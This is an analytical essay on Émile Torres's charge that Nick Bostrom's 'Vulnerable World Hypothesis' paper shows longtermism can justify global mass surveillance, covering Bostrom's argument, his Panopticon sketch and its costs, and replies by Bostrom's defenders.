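# Émile Torres's criticism of Nick Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis" and mass surveillance

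## Bostrom's argument from dangerous inventions to mass surveillance

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the conjecture that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless policing and global governance become far stronger. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a general defence against this danger would need worldwide real-time surveillance. Émile Torres, a philosopher and intellectual historian, cites the paper as evidence that longtermism can justify authoritarian measures. Bostrom's defenders reply that he analyses what would follow if the hypothesis were true and recommends nothing.

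Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority or, in its strong form, the overriding one. Longtermists worry above all about existential catastrophes, events that cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's future potential. Bostrom was for years the best-known academic writing on such events, and he directed the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre open from 2005 to 2024. Torres once shared the longtermist outlook and defended it in a book, as Torres recounts in *Against longtermism* (2021). Bostrom's 2019 paper on the hypothesis appeared in the journal Global Policy. Ćirković calls it widely cited in a later article for the same journal, *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*.

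### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom pictures human creativity as drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than special care. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

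To show what a black ball might look like, Bostrom imagines a different history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and later work showed that a weapon needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a weapon could be made by putting together a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right way. Szilard would then face a dilemma, because he could persuade few colleagues to stop publishing without explaining his alarm, and explaining it would spread the knowledge. Suppose he persuaded the American government, as he in fact did with Einstein's help, and it closed every university physics department. The dismissed physicists would still speculate about the secret, some of them would guess right, and scientists abroad would discover it on their own.

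Once bombs began to go off, governments could try to confiscate the glass and the batteries. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, he imagines on-the-spot executions for possession, paid informants, frequent raids on homes and continuous digital monitoring, in a world that has abandoned many of its cities and given up electricity. In the pessimistic one, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody has the means to build another bomb. His "easy nukes" example matters to the rest of the argument because physicists learned how hard bombs are to make only by doing the physics. Nobody chose that difficulty, and the next dangerous technology might be easier to make.

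### What the hypothesis claims

In its exact form, the hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization sufficiently exits what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

1. Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly disapproves of the act.
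2. Limited global governance. The world has no dependable way of solving coordination problems between states when vital security interests are at stake.
3. Diverse motives. Many actors pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves. He calls these few the apocalyptic residual.

The anarchy in question therefore exists within states as well as between them. Murders happen even in well-run countries. Societies survive them because one murderer can do only limited damage, and the hypothesis concerns a world in which that limit no longer holds.

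Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP that lasts over a decade. With the 2019 population of about 7.7 billion, the first threshold is nearly 1.2 billion deaths. As a share of population, that is more than double the combined toll of both world wars and the Spanish flu. He mentions a version of the hypothesis that sets the bar at existential catastrophe, but he prefers the lower bar because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic change. He expects that even people who distrust government surveillance would accept much more of it to prevent disasters well short of extinction. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

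### Four ways to be vulnerable

A Type-1 vulnerability exists when some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely, given the semi-anarchic default condition. The harder a technology is to use, the more destructive it must be to qualify. Suppose that five semi-skilled people, working for a year, could build one bulky bomb of a few kilotons. Bostrom thinks this might not qualify, since most cities would probably escape destruction. If the same effort could produce a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, it would qualify, because only one group would need to succeed.

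Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the residual and cannot be deterred. In a population of 7.7 billion, one in a million is 7,700 people. If each of them attacked once and killed 150,000 people on average, the total would reach the 15 per cent mark. Bostrom offers no data for the figure. He argues that people vary so much that some fraction will choose almost any act, however self-defeating, whether from hatred, delusion, a plan of extortion or curiosity about what would happen. Even if the estimate were ten times too high, the world of easy nukes would not be safe, although 770 attackers would each have to kill about 1.5 million people, or do comparable economic damage. The number of these people who could use the technology matters more. With easy nukes nearly all of them could, which is why he chose the example.

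The remaining types do not depend on unusual motives. In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, usually states, can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Two nuclear powers would be in this position if whichever struck first could safely destroy the other's arsenal. In Type-2b, many actors have incentives to do slightly damaging things that add up to devastation. Bostrom's example is a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would warm it by 15 or 20 degrees. In Type-0, people adopt a technology in good faith because they expect it to do more good than harm, but a hidden flaw causes it to destroy civilization.

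Surveillance is central only to Type-1, where individuals hide their preparations and the state must catch them before they act. In the Type-2b case of greenhouse gases, the emissions take time to build up, so a government can punish polluters afterwards and does not need to catch them all. Some Type-2b cases might require more surveillance, and Bostrom gives the example of an invention that let criminal enterprises grow far beyond their present scale. Type-0 catastrophes are accidents, so surveillance would find no one plotting them.

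The difficulty is greater with Type-2a vulnerabilities, because the threat comes from the same states that would conduct the surveillance. Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states have depended on the modern state's control of its own population through taxation, conscription and propaganda. Better surveillance might help countries verify arms treaties, but he finds it equally plausible that, without reliable means of settling international disputes, stronger domestic control would on balance create or worsen Type-2a vulnerabilities. In a note he adds that an automated police force could remove the fear of revolt that now restrains a ruler from killing a large part of the population, though he thinks the same technology would often weaken the ruler's motive for doing so.

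### Ruling out the alternatives

Under the hypothesis, devastation depends on continued invention and on the three features of the default condition, so there are four possible ways to avoid it. Humanity could stop developing technology, change the range of human motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, or establish effective global governance. Bostrom argues that the first two hold only limited promise.

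Stopping technology altogether would mean ending inventive activity almost everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic, and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe, because it would cause permanent stagnation. He does favour slowing particular technologies through what he calls differential technological development, which means holding back dangerous inventions and hastening protective ones. For example, he would discourage work on enriching uranium by laser because it could make weapons material cheaper to produce. But this approach mostly delays the danger, and cannot by itself deal with a technology if defence against it stays much harder than attack for decades.

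Changing people's motives would reduce the risk from a Type-1 vulnerability only slightly. Nobody knows how many attackers a future black ball would require, so Bostrom proposes treating each order of magnitude as about equally likely. If the number required starts at one, the chance that the 7,700 willing attackers mentioned above are enough is proportional to the base-10 logarithm of 7,700, which is about 3.89. Halving their number to 3,850 lowers the logarithm to 3.59. This cuts the risk by about 8 per cent, which agrees with Bostrom's rough figure of 5 or 10 per cent. Screening the staff of a few laboratories could help more in a technology's early years, while only specialists can use it.

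Making a handful of powerful states more peaceable would reduce Type-2a risk considerably. Bostrom remarks that a safe first strike would be far less alarming between countries that regarded each other as Finland and Sweden do. For Type-2b, he imagines an act that saves each person who does it a fraction of their income but devastates civilization if half the world does it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent would tempt half the world. If people became so much more altruistic that it took 2 per cent, this would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between the old threshold and the new one.

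Narrower measures also have limits. Secrecy fails because others can rediscover the idea, and restricting materials fails when they are already everywhere, as glass and batteries are. Even certain capture would not deter everyone in the apocalyptic residual, because these people do not care enough about the consequences. One inventor's caution does little when many rivals are careless.

Critics do not accept all of these steps, but anyone who does is left with preventive policing and global governance. Bostrom uses "preventive policing" to mean stopping a forbidden act before anyone carries it out, through surveillance and interception. *How vulnerable is the world?* (2021), a version of the argument that Bostrom and van der Merwe wrote for general readers, defines global governance more plainly, as a world order with one decision-making entity. That entity could be a world government, a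 dominant power or a very robust system of cooperation between states.

Some dangers would require both surveillance and global governance. If one malicious release of a pathogen could kill billions, every country would have to watch its citizens. A state that declined to, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would in Bostrom's words be "a delinquent member of the international community", comparable to a failed state that shelters terrorists. Effective global governance could compel it to comply.

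### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom sketches a system of very intensive surveillance that he calls the High-tech Panopticon. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's movements and the objects nearby. If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" watches and decides what to do. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. A wearer who ignores repeated warnings may be arrested. People may take the tag off only in places with adequate sensors, which include most buildings and vehicles.

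Bostrom's sketch includes safeguards. Software blurs intimate parts of the body and can withhold faces and names until an investigation needs them, while AI and human overseers monitor the officers for abuse. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens view an anonymized feed, and the authorities see the original only if at least ten of them vote to take it further. Torres, in the Nautilus article *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready*, found the scheme dystopian. Bostrom himself states that the Orwellian name is intentional, as a reminder of the full range of ways someone could use such a system.

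Bostrom writes that if the cost of monitoring one person for a year fell to around $140, the whole world could be watched continuously for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For 7.7 billion people, that would cost about $1.08 trillion a year. The United Nations' *Gross domestic product and gross domestic product per capita* (2022) puts world output in 2019 at $87.7 trillion at market exchange rates, which makes the share 1.2 per cent. His claim does hold at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for differences in price levels and so counts the output of poorer countries at a higher value. By this measure, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) gives 2019 output as $140.6 trillion, for a share of 0.77 per cent, and the World Bank's *The size of the world economy in 2019* gives $133 trillion, for a share of 0.81 per cent.

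| World output | Measure | Cost at $140 a head |
|---|---|---|
| $87.7 trillion (United Nations, 2019) | Market exchange rates | 1.2% |
| $140.6 trillion (IMF, 2019) | Purchasing power parity | 0.77% |
| $133 trillion (World Bank, 2019) | Purchasing power parity | 0.81% |

Bostrom does not say whether he measured world output at market rates or by purchasing power. Market rates seem better for estimating the cost of cameras and data centres, which countries buy on world markets, and purchasing power seems better for the wages of monitoring-station staff. The choice no longer matters because output has grown. The IMF projects output of $126.3 trillion at market rates for 2026, and 1 per cent of that would cover $140 for each of 9 billion people, more than are alive today. The $140 figure is less well supported, since Bostrom introduces it with an "if" and does not derive it. He thinks that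 at that price the system, if it worked as advertised, would plausibly save money overall by nearly eliminating many crimes and, with them, much of the cost of courts and prisons.

Political consent is harder to estimate. Societies might drift into near-total monitoring because each step is convenient, or a visible threat might frighten governments into building it quickly. Bostrom expects that if a few major cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, and would see a Panopticon as overwhelmingly urgent. Without such warnings, the will to act might never form.

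### Why the system might have to come first

Bostrom doubts that it would work to wait and build the surveillance only if a black ball comes into view. His evidence about global governance is the Cold War. Both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real possibility, and both could have reduced the danger by giving up most of their weapons, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Negotiators need time to answer objections, settle terms and set up institutions, and a single reluctant country can delay the others for years.

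A reliable Panopticon for preventive policing would take many years to build, but the world might have very little warning that it needed one. Bostrom imagines that a leading biology laboratory published a result last week and that a blogger is now uploading a post on how anyone could use it for mass destruction. In an unfavourable case, the world would have hours or days to switch on intense social control. The destruction of cities would win public support for the system, but by then it would be too late to start building it.

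Bostrom therefore considers building the capability in advance and keeping it mostly on standby. This would already move the world some way out of the semi-anarchic default condition, since the power to intercept would exist. He concedes that it would also bring some of the harms of intense social control and might make oppression more likely, and he quotes a 2013 warning from Julian Sanchez. Sanchez imagined a state that installed compulsory cameras in every home but for many years used them only under warrant. He warned that such an architecture would be hard to dismantle, and too potent a tool if it fell into the hands of people who, from panic or malice, wished to turn it on the public. Bostrom calls the standby system "turnkey totalitarianism" and accepts that building one creates a risk even if nobody intends to use it.

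Bostrom proposes "structured transparency" as a safeguard. The system would run only with the permission of several independent parties, and each decision-maker would receive only the facts they legitimately need, with names and other details removed where possible. He thinks cryptography and machine learning might make such a system both highly effective and "somewhat resistant" to misuse. He leaves open how likely this is in practice, and in a note he lists ways it could go wrong. Someone might subvert the project while building it, or design flaws might appear only after a period of normal operation. Even a system that worked as intended could inspire imitations elsewhere that lack its democratic protections.

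Bostrom also argues, in reply to the fear of totalitarianism, that an early and well-meant project could lower the total risk. If nobody builds a careful system in calm times, a frightened government may build a careless one in a crisis. Even if the project raised the risk, he writes, the increase "might be worth accepting" for a general ability to stop Type-1 threats.

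## Torres's charge that longtermism can justify mass surveillance

In the October 2019 Nautilus article, Torres called the Panopticon dystopian but partly accepted it. The article was about "omniviolence", the political scientist Daniel Deudney's word for what can result when anyone can attack anyone else on a large scale. Torres took an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which three people program 10 million tiny explosive drones. If one drone in ten finds its target, a million people die. Torres then cited Thomas Hobbes, who justified the state as a bargain in which people give up some freedom for security. A state that can no longer protect anyone loses that justification. Torres granted that corrupt officials could exploit a global surveillance system, but wrote that it "may still be a better option" than one catastrophe after another.

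Torres had published a chapter on superintelligence and governance the year before, and in the article tentatively suggested a related answer to the problem of abuse. A superintelligent machine designed to govern fairly could take over political power, so nobody would need to worry constantly about rulers misusing the data. Torres called the proposal "fantastical" but asked whether anyone had a better one. Torres also allowed that defensive technology might keep ahead of attackers, in which case the problem would not arise. Torres based this whole case on the danger to people living under threat of attack, and did not appeal to the value of a vast future population.

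### From a lesser evil to a warning sign

By 2021 Torres was writing against longtermism. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs in 2021, Torres described it as a secular religion containing "all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe" and warned that people who believe the stakes are cosmic may use extraordinary means against anyone in their way. Torres extended this charge to surveillance in the Aeon essay of October 2021, writing that Bostrom had argued "we should seriously consider" a global, invasive surveillance system.

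Torres presented that claim alongside Bostrom's remarks on pre-emptive war and one of his calculations. Bostrom supposes a 1 per cent chance that 10⁵⁴ people will exist in the future, and concludes that reducing existential risk by even 10⁻¹⁸ of a percentage point would be worth as much as 10²⁰ human lives. (The numbers actually multiply to 10³² lives, so he understated his result by a factor of a trillion.) In 2019 Torres had compared surveillance with other ways of surviving omniviolence, but in Aeon Torres presented it as an example of where longtermist reasoning leads.

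Avital Balwit, a researcher at Bostrom's institute, published a reply, and Torres answered it almost line by line in *A Harmful Idea*. There, Torres directs readers to a paper they might find horrifying for its "apparent endorsement of mass global, invasive surveillance". Torres does not name the paper in that sentence, but the description fits Bostrom's 2019 paper, "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis".

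Torres returned to longtermism in at least four essays for Salon in 2022, two of which mention surveillance. The first, *Elon Musk, Twitter and the future*, appeared on 30 April, after Musk struck a deal to buy Twitter. In its one sentence on surveillance, Torres wrote that Bostrom "suggested that we should seriously consider" a "centralized, invasive, global surveillance system" to protect civilization from terrorists. *How Elon Musk sees the future*, published on 17 July, is about Musk's interest in Bostrom's work and mentions neither surveillance nor the 2019 paper. The 20 August essay also mentions neither, as Torres deliberately set aside the dangers of the ideology to describe the community that produced it.

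The last of the four, *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"* (Torres, 2022), appeared on 20 November, after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had given heavily to longtermist causes. In it, Torres wrote that Bostrom, in a journal for policymakers, had "dabbled with the idea" of a system to monitor everyone on the planet. "Dabbled" is much weaker than "argued", but Torres's general warning has changed little. Torres told Farsight, a futures magazine, that true believers could use longtermism to justify "extreme measures, including violence".

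### The charge in premises

Torres does not lay the charge out formally. Put together from the texts of 2021 and 2022, it has four premises:

1. On the longtermist view, humanity's long-term potential has overriding moral weight.
2. An end that large can seem to justify almost any means.
3. Bostrom's 2019 paper shows a leading longtermist reasoning in this way about surveillance.
4. Powerful people might act on such reasoning.

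Torres concludes that longtermism is dangerous. This conclusion requires only that a believer would think the surveillance justified, which is why Torres sometimes puts "justify" in quotation marks. Showing that a careful longtermist would reject the Panopticon is therefore not enough to answer the charge, since Torres also worries about careless ones.

The first premise is true by definition of strong longtermism and false of the weaker form. Torres makes nearly the same distinction between "radical" and "moderate" longtermism. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill defends the moderate kind in *What We Owe the Future*, his 2022 book for general readers. Torres regards this moderation as marketing, because MacAskill has said that he is most sympathetic to the radical version and thinks it is probably right.

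An employee of the Future of Humanity Institute objected instead that Torres conflates longtermism with technological utopianism, by which the employee meant the hope that technologically enhanced "posthumans" will spread through space and live in enormous numbers inside computer simulations. Torres relies heavily for this picture on Bostrom's early papers, which do not use the word "longtermism". MacAskill proposed the term only in 2017, and his definitions leave open what would make the future good, so someone who wants to preserve natural beauty and someone who wants to redesign the human body could both be longtermists. The employee conceded that some early proponents had overemphasized the utopian side.

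Torres replied that the target had always been the longtermism in Bostrom's work and in recent publications by MacAskill, Toby Ord and Hilary Greaves. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* makes the same complaint about Torres's later criticism of "TESCREAL", an acronym for a bundle of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. It argues that Torres treats everyone who holds one of these ideas as holding all the rest, although plenty of effective altruists worry about advanced AI without being transhumanists.

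The objection seems fair as a description of what longtermists believe, but it does little to answer the charge about surveillance. The danger in the second premise comes from the number of lives at stake, which can be huge without any posthumans. Current Affairs cites an example from Greaves and MacAskill that assumes "only" 10¹⁴ future people. On that figure, cutting the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would be as valuable as saving a million lives. If ten billion ordinary people lived on Earth each century, the total would reach 10¹⁴ in a million years.

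### Whether the end would justify the means

Torres relies for the second premise on Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who is broadly sympathetic to longtermism. In a passage that Torres quotes in both the Aeon essay and the November Salon essay, Häggström worries about politicians who take Bostrom's calculations literally. He imagines the head of the CIA telling the president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon to wipe out humanity and has a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding. Nobody knows who or where he is. A president who accepted Bostrom's argument and did the arithmetic might decide to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons.

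The calculation depends almost entirely on future people. A one-in-a-million chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, so if only present lives count, it would be absurd to prevent them with a strike that kills Germany's roughly 83 million inhabitants. If another 10¹⁴ people are yet to live, the same chance amounts to an expected loss of 100 million lives, and the calculation slightly favours the strike. Even the smallest future population that Torres quotes is large enough to produce this result.

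The institute's employee answered that the president in this story has made a mistake, because destroying Germany could set off a wider nuclear war, among other dangers, and so might raise existential risk overall. The president also treats the director's one-in-a-million figure, a rough personal guess, as if it were an exact probability in a philosopher's example. Both points are sound, but the employee also admitted some sympathy with the worry that policymakers could misread longtermism as a clean, logical justification for extreme acts. Häggström feared something similar. He still supports longtermism, and defenders report that he resents seeing the passage quoted as if he did not.

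Mass surveillance raises a more specific difficulty for the second premise, because it could make a world tyranny permanent. Such a tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if it left everyone alive. Balwit's list of existential risks, which Torres reproduces, includes global totalitarianism. A surveillance system that can stop every plotter can probably stop every dissident too, so a consistent longtermist has to count the risk of permanent tyranny against it.

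Let *V* be the value of the future. Suppose that a surveillance system lowers the chance of extinction by *p* and raises the chance of permanent tyranny by *q*, and that either outcome would forfeit nearly all of *V*. The expected gain is then about

*V* × (*p* − *q*).

If a surveillance system's chance of causing permanent tyranny (*q*) is larger than the chance of extinction it removes (*p*), it does more harm than good, and a bigger future makes the harm worse. Removing a 1 per cent chance of extinction by creating a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny would be wrong on longtermist grounds whether the future held a trillion people or 10⁵⁴. The huge numbers that alarm Torres therefore do not by themselves justify surveillance. Whether it is justified depends on *p* and *q*, and nobody has good estimates of either.

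This helps only against tyranny that lasts. A surveillance state that imprisoned tens of millions of people and then collapsed after sixty years, leaving humanity free to recover, would not be an existential catastrophe, and its victims would count for very little in a sum dominated by *V*. Torres has a strong point here. Current Affairs quotes Bostrom describing even the world wars as "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole, and a leader who thought that way could regard decades of oppression as a modest harm, worth accepting for a small cut in extinction risk.

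Longtermists can resist this argument by holding that people have rights which limit what anyone may do for the sake of the future. Many hold such a view, or give weight to several moral theories because they are unsure which is correct. But these limits come from their other moral views. The second premise holds for someone who judges actions only by their expected value, because that person recognizes no such limits.

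### Whether the surveillance argument needs longtermism

The third premise is the weakest. Bostrom's threshold for devastation lies below existential catastrophe, so his argument can rest on present lives alone. The death of 15 per cent of 8 billion people would mean 1.2 billion deaths, and a 1 per cent chance of that is 12 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. A person who thinks we owe nothing to possible people could still find this a serious reason for surveillance. Torres came close to this view in Nautilus, for Hobbesian reasons.

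Torres's best answer is that longtermism greatly strengthens the case for surveillance. Spread over 8 billion people, 12 million expected deaths is a 0.15 per cent risk for each person, and many would accept that risk rather than wear a camera for life. But if one such disaster in a thousand led to extinction, removing the 1 per cent chance of disaster would also remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction. With 10¹⁴ people still to come, that would save another billion expected lives, about 83 times the original 12 million. Objections about privacy and abuse that might outweigh 12 million deaths look much weaker against a billion. Torres points to this link in the November essay, remarking that the destruction of civilization "could pose an existential risk".

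Bostrom's case for surveillance does not depend on that multiplication, however. Torres has to read the 2019 paper together with Bostrom's earlier work on the value of the future to find it, as the Aeon essay does. A reader who accepted both would have a stronger reason for surveillance than the paper alone provides. This supports the claim that longtermism could strengthen the case for surveillance, which is weaker than the claim that Bostrom reasoned this way in 2019.

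How far Bostrom holds the view behind the sums is also disputed. In Current Affairs, Torres quoted him as making the reduction of existential risk "priority number one, two, three, and four", but left out the sentence's opening words, "for standard utilitarians". Balwit objected that Bostrom was exploring what follows from one ethical theory without endorsing it. Torres answered that the target was the view Bostrom had set out, whatever Bostrom personally believed. Torres's Salon essays of July and November 2022 include the missing words.

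### Who might act on it

Torres has evidence of influence for the fourth premise, but none of it involves anyone trying to build the surveillance system Bostrom described. Salon reports that Musk called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy". Bankman-Fried put $12 million behind the unsuccessful congressional campaign of Carrick Flynn, a longtermist affiliated with Bostrom's institute. Torres adds that the study of existential risk has an activist side and aims to change policy. The institute's employee thought such claims of influence were exaggerated, and noted that the $1.5 million Musk gave the institute was a small sum by his standards.

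In the November essay, Torres acknowledges knowing of no radical longtermist who is calling for anything like the attack on Germany. Torres argues from precedent, borrowing from the philosopher Peter Singer, who observed that Marx never expected a regime governing in his name to terrorize its people. By the same reasoning, Bostrom's safeguards would not bind a later ruler who took up his idea.

FTX is the closest thing to a real case. Torres suggested that longtermism may have led Bankman-Fried to think a little fraud was acceptable for the greater good. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, but longtermism's role in the fraud remains Torres's conjecture.

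Mass surveillance has grown for reasons other than longtermism. In *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, Midlane (2025) introduced an interview with Torres by describing the "full-blown surveillance apparatus" that a handful of technology firms have built in their pursuit of personal data. Those firms did not need a theory about future generations to build it, and a government frightened by a terrorist attack would not need one either. However, longtermism could give officials a further reason to keep such a system running after the fear had passed.

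## Whether Bostrom recommends surveillance or only analyses it

Torres's charge depends on Bostrom's paper being more than a thought experiment. If Bostrom only worked out what would follow in an imaginary world, the paper would be weak evidence that longtermists can reason their way to mass surveillance. Defenders say this is all he did, and critics say he was arguing for surveillance. Both sides can quote him accurately because he treats the idea in several different ways in the same paper.

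An author can do four things with a drastic measure. A medical example shows how they differ:

1. State a conditional: "If the tumour is malignant, only surgery will remove it." Someone can accept this and still believe the tumour is harmless.
2. Give a pro tanto reason, which counts in favour of something but which other reasons can outweigh: "It may be malignant, and that counts in favour of operating."
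3. Reach an all-things-considered judgement, a verdict after weighing every relevant reason: "Even allowing for the risks of surgery, you should have it."
4. Urge action: "Book the operation this week."

The conditional gives the doctor a pro tanto reason to operate only when combined with some probability that the tumour is malignant. The doctor also has to know how dangerous the operation is before reaching a verdict.

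### What Bostrom commits himself to

Much of what Bostrom writes about surveillance is conditional. In a box headed "Policy Implications" at the front of the article, he considers discoveries that would let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people. He writes that civilization "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to have a general capacity to deal with them. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true and says that arguing for it is not a primary purpose of the paper. A reader could accept the claim in the box and still oppose all surveillance because they think no such discovery is coming.

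But Bostrom also argues that anyone who gives the hypothesis some chance of being true has a reason now to support stronger surveillance. He calls the protection that surveillance and global governance would offer "a considerable reason in favor of bringing about those conditions", and adds that the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. In his conclusion he describes "a pro tanto reason to support strengthening surveillance capabilities". He thinks everyone should give the hypothesis some chance, since he finds it unreasonable to be "at all confident" that it is false.

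The reason could be a strong one. If being confident means being at least 90 per cent sure, then Bostrom's reader, who is not confident that the hypothesis is false, must give it more than a 10 per cent chance of being true. At 10 per cent, the 1.2 billion deaths that mark his threshold amount to 120 million expected deaths. Surveillance could prevent only some of them, because several of the vulnerabilities he describes call for global governance instead. Even so, a reader who accepts these numbers and never estimates the harms of surveillance will probably favour it.

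Bostrom also writes that this reason should make people's evaluation of such policies "more favourable than it otherwise would have been". Critics can fairly cite the phrase, but it is only a comparison. Someone strongly opposed to global surveillance could view it slightly more favourably and still oppose it.

Bostrom says his argument supports the policing capacity to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns, but not wider control. His limits on global governance are less reassuring. He writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one superpower became dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. He adds that the required capacity need not work by fully legitimate means.

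Bostrom writes that his paper "offers no judgment about the overall balance of these arguments", and he repeats the point in the conclusion. He says he will write almost nothing about the downsides, partly because they are already well known, and warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are weak.

Bostrom does list some downsides. Despots could protect themselves from rebellion, and an intolerant majority could leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. People who felt permanently on the record might become bland and conventional. If a pernicious ideology captured a world government, political progress might end forever. He spends six sentences on these downsides and the next five on benefits unrelated to black balls, such as less crime, more social trust and an end to wars between states. In this passage he cites a 2018 work by Torres, presumably the chapter on superintelligence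 and governance.

Bostrom comes closest to a verdict when he remarks that a net increase in the risk of totalitarianism "might be worth accepting". Here he weighs a cost of surveillance against a benefit, which he elsewhere says is outside the scope of the paper. He stops short of a judgement by saying "might", but the remark still leans towards accepting the risk, since he does not describe the cases in which it would be too high.

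Bostrom does recommend some things. He tells researchers not to work on bioweapons and to think twice before speeding up the development of DNA synthesis machines. In the policy box he writes that we should use times of relative peace to build stronger ways of resolving international disputes. The box's item on surveillance uses "would need" instead of "should". This difference supports his defenders, because it suggests that he asks for action where he wants it, but they go too far if they say he recommends nothing.

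Bostrom suggests that anyone who wants to protect civilization in practice start with partial measures. Most concern biotechnology: tracking key materials, monitoring scientists in laboratories, checking staff backgrounds, and tightening the rules on whom suppliers may sell to. A few closely watched companies could also offer DNA synthesis as a service, so that private buyers would not own the machines. Some of this is surveillance, but it covers specialists at work rather than everyone all the time.

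He then warns that such measures cover only some scenarios and may not last. He concludes that anyone who can influence policing or global governance "should consider that fundamental changes in those domains may be the only way" to gain general protection. Read literally, he is asking powerful people to keep a possibility in mind. But this is the last sentence of the paper's main text, and there would be little point in considering the possibility if they were never to act on it. It seems fair to call this encouragement, though it falls well short of a call to build the Panopticon.

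### How accurately Torres describes the paper

In the Aeon essay, Torres writes that Bostrom argued "we should seriously consider" a global surveillance system. This differs slightly from Bostrom's own wording, which asks people to consider that sweeping changes may be the only general protection. More importantly, Torres's sentence omits that Bostrom's argument depends on a hypothesis he regards as unproven, and that he withholds a verdict on surveillance even if the hypothesis is true.

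In Nautilus, Torres had gone further, saying that Bostrom saw universal surveillance as "the only way" to defend against a global catastrophe. But Bostrom writes that it "may be the only way" to gain a general ability to cope with dangerous inventions. He also describes narrower defences against particular catastrophes, and thinks domestic surveillance might make wars between states more likely. Hostility to longtermism cannot explain Torres's overstatement, because Torres partly accepted the scheme in 2019.

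Torres's later descriptions vary. "Apparent endorsement", from *A Harmful Idea*, is too strong even with "apparent", since endorsing a policy means judging it right on balance. "Dabbled with the idea", from Salon, is too weak for a paper that estimates the system's cost per person and discusses how to safeguard it. Torres could have said, accurately and without weakening the charge much, that Bostrom sees the chance of a devastating invention as a considerable reason to strengthen surveillance but leaves open whether the reasons against it are stronger.

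### What the defenders reply

Haydn Belfield wrote the earliest reply, answering a longer critique that Torres had published as a short book. Belfield (2021), *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, was posted on 8 March on the Effective Altruism Forum, the main online meeting place of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can. It includes a section headed "Justifies surveillance".

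Belfield treats surveillance as a policy that Bostrom had proposed, not as a hypothetical he was only analysing. Belfield discusses it under the wider heading "Problematic policy proposals" and argues that longtermists can reject it. They can argue that Bostrom is wrong about the source of the danger, since the gravest risks so far have come from states and large companies, and that surveillance of individuals would bring too little benefit to justify it. This is a good defence of longtermism but does little to defend Bostrom, and Belfield grants that "many of the criticisms of Bostrom strike true".

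Balwit, replying to Torres's Current Affairs and Aeon essays, complained that Torres takes statements from academic philosophy out of context and judges them as if they were direct policy advice. Balwit joked that if we read all philosophers this way, we would worry about letting them near trolleys, a reference to the thought experiment in which someone can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Balwit had drafted a section on surveillance and pre-emptive war but cut it to keep the reply short, so the published version does not apply this defence to the 2019 paper. The defence would work well for the story of the easy bomb, but less well for the paper's list of policy implications, which was published in the journal Global Policy.

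Ozy Brennan makes a broader version of the same point in Asterisk, suggesting that Torres may really object to analytic moral philosophy. Philosophers in this tradition ask, for example, whether to save one child or ten embryos from a burning building. They pose such repugnant questions to find where people's intuitions conflict with their stated principles, and a philosopher who argues for one side need not intend to act on it. Brennan adds that Torres has found little evidence of effective altruists or longtermists acting on these thought experiments in real life.

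Brennan also concedes that most ethicists ignore their own conclusions once they leave the classroom, whereas effective altruists act on some of theirs, "and there, of course, comes the danger". An author writing for such readers has less excuse for treating an argument as a mere exercise. Their willingness to act does not turn Bostrom's pro tanto reason into a recommendation, but it makes it more likely that some reader will treat it as one.

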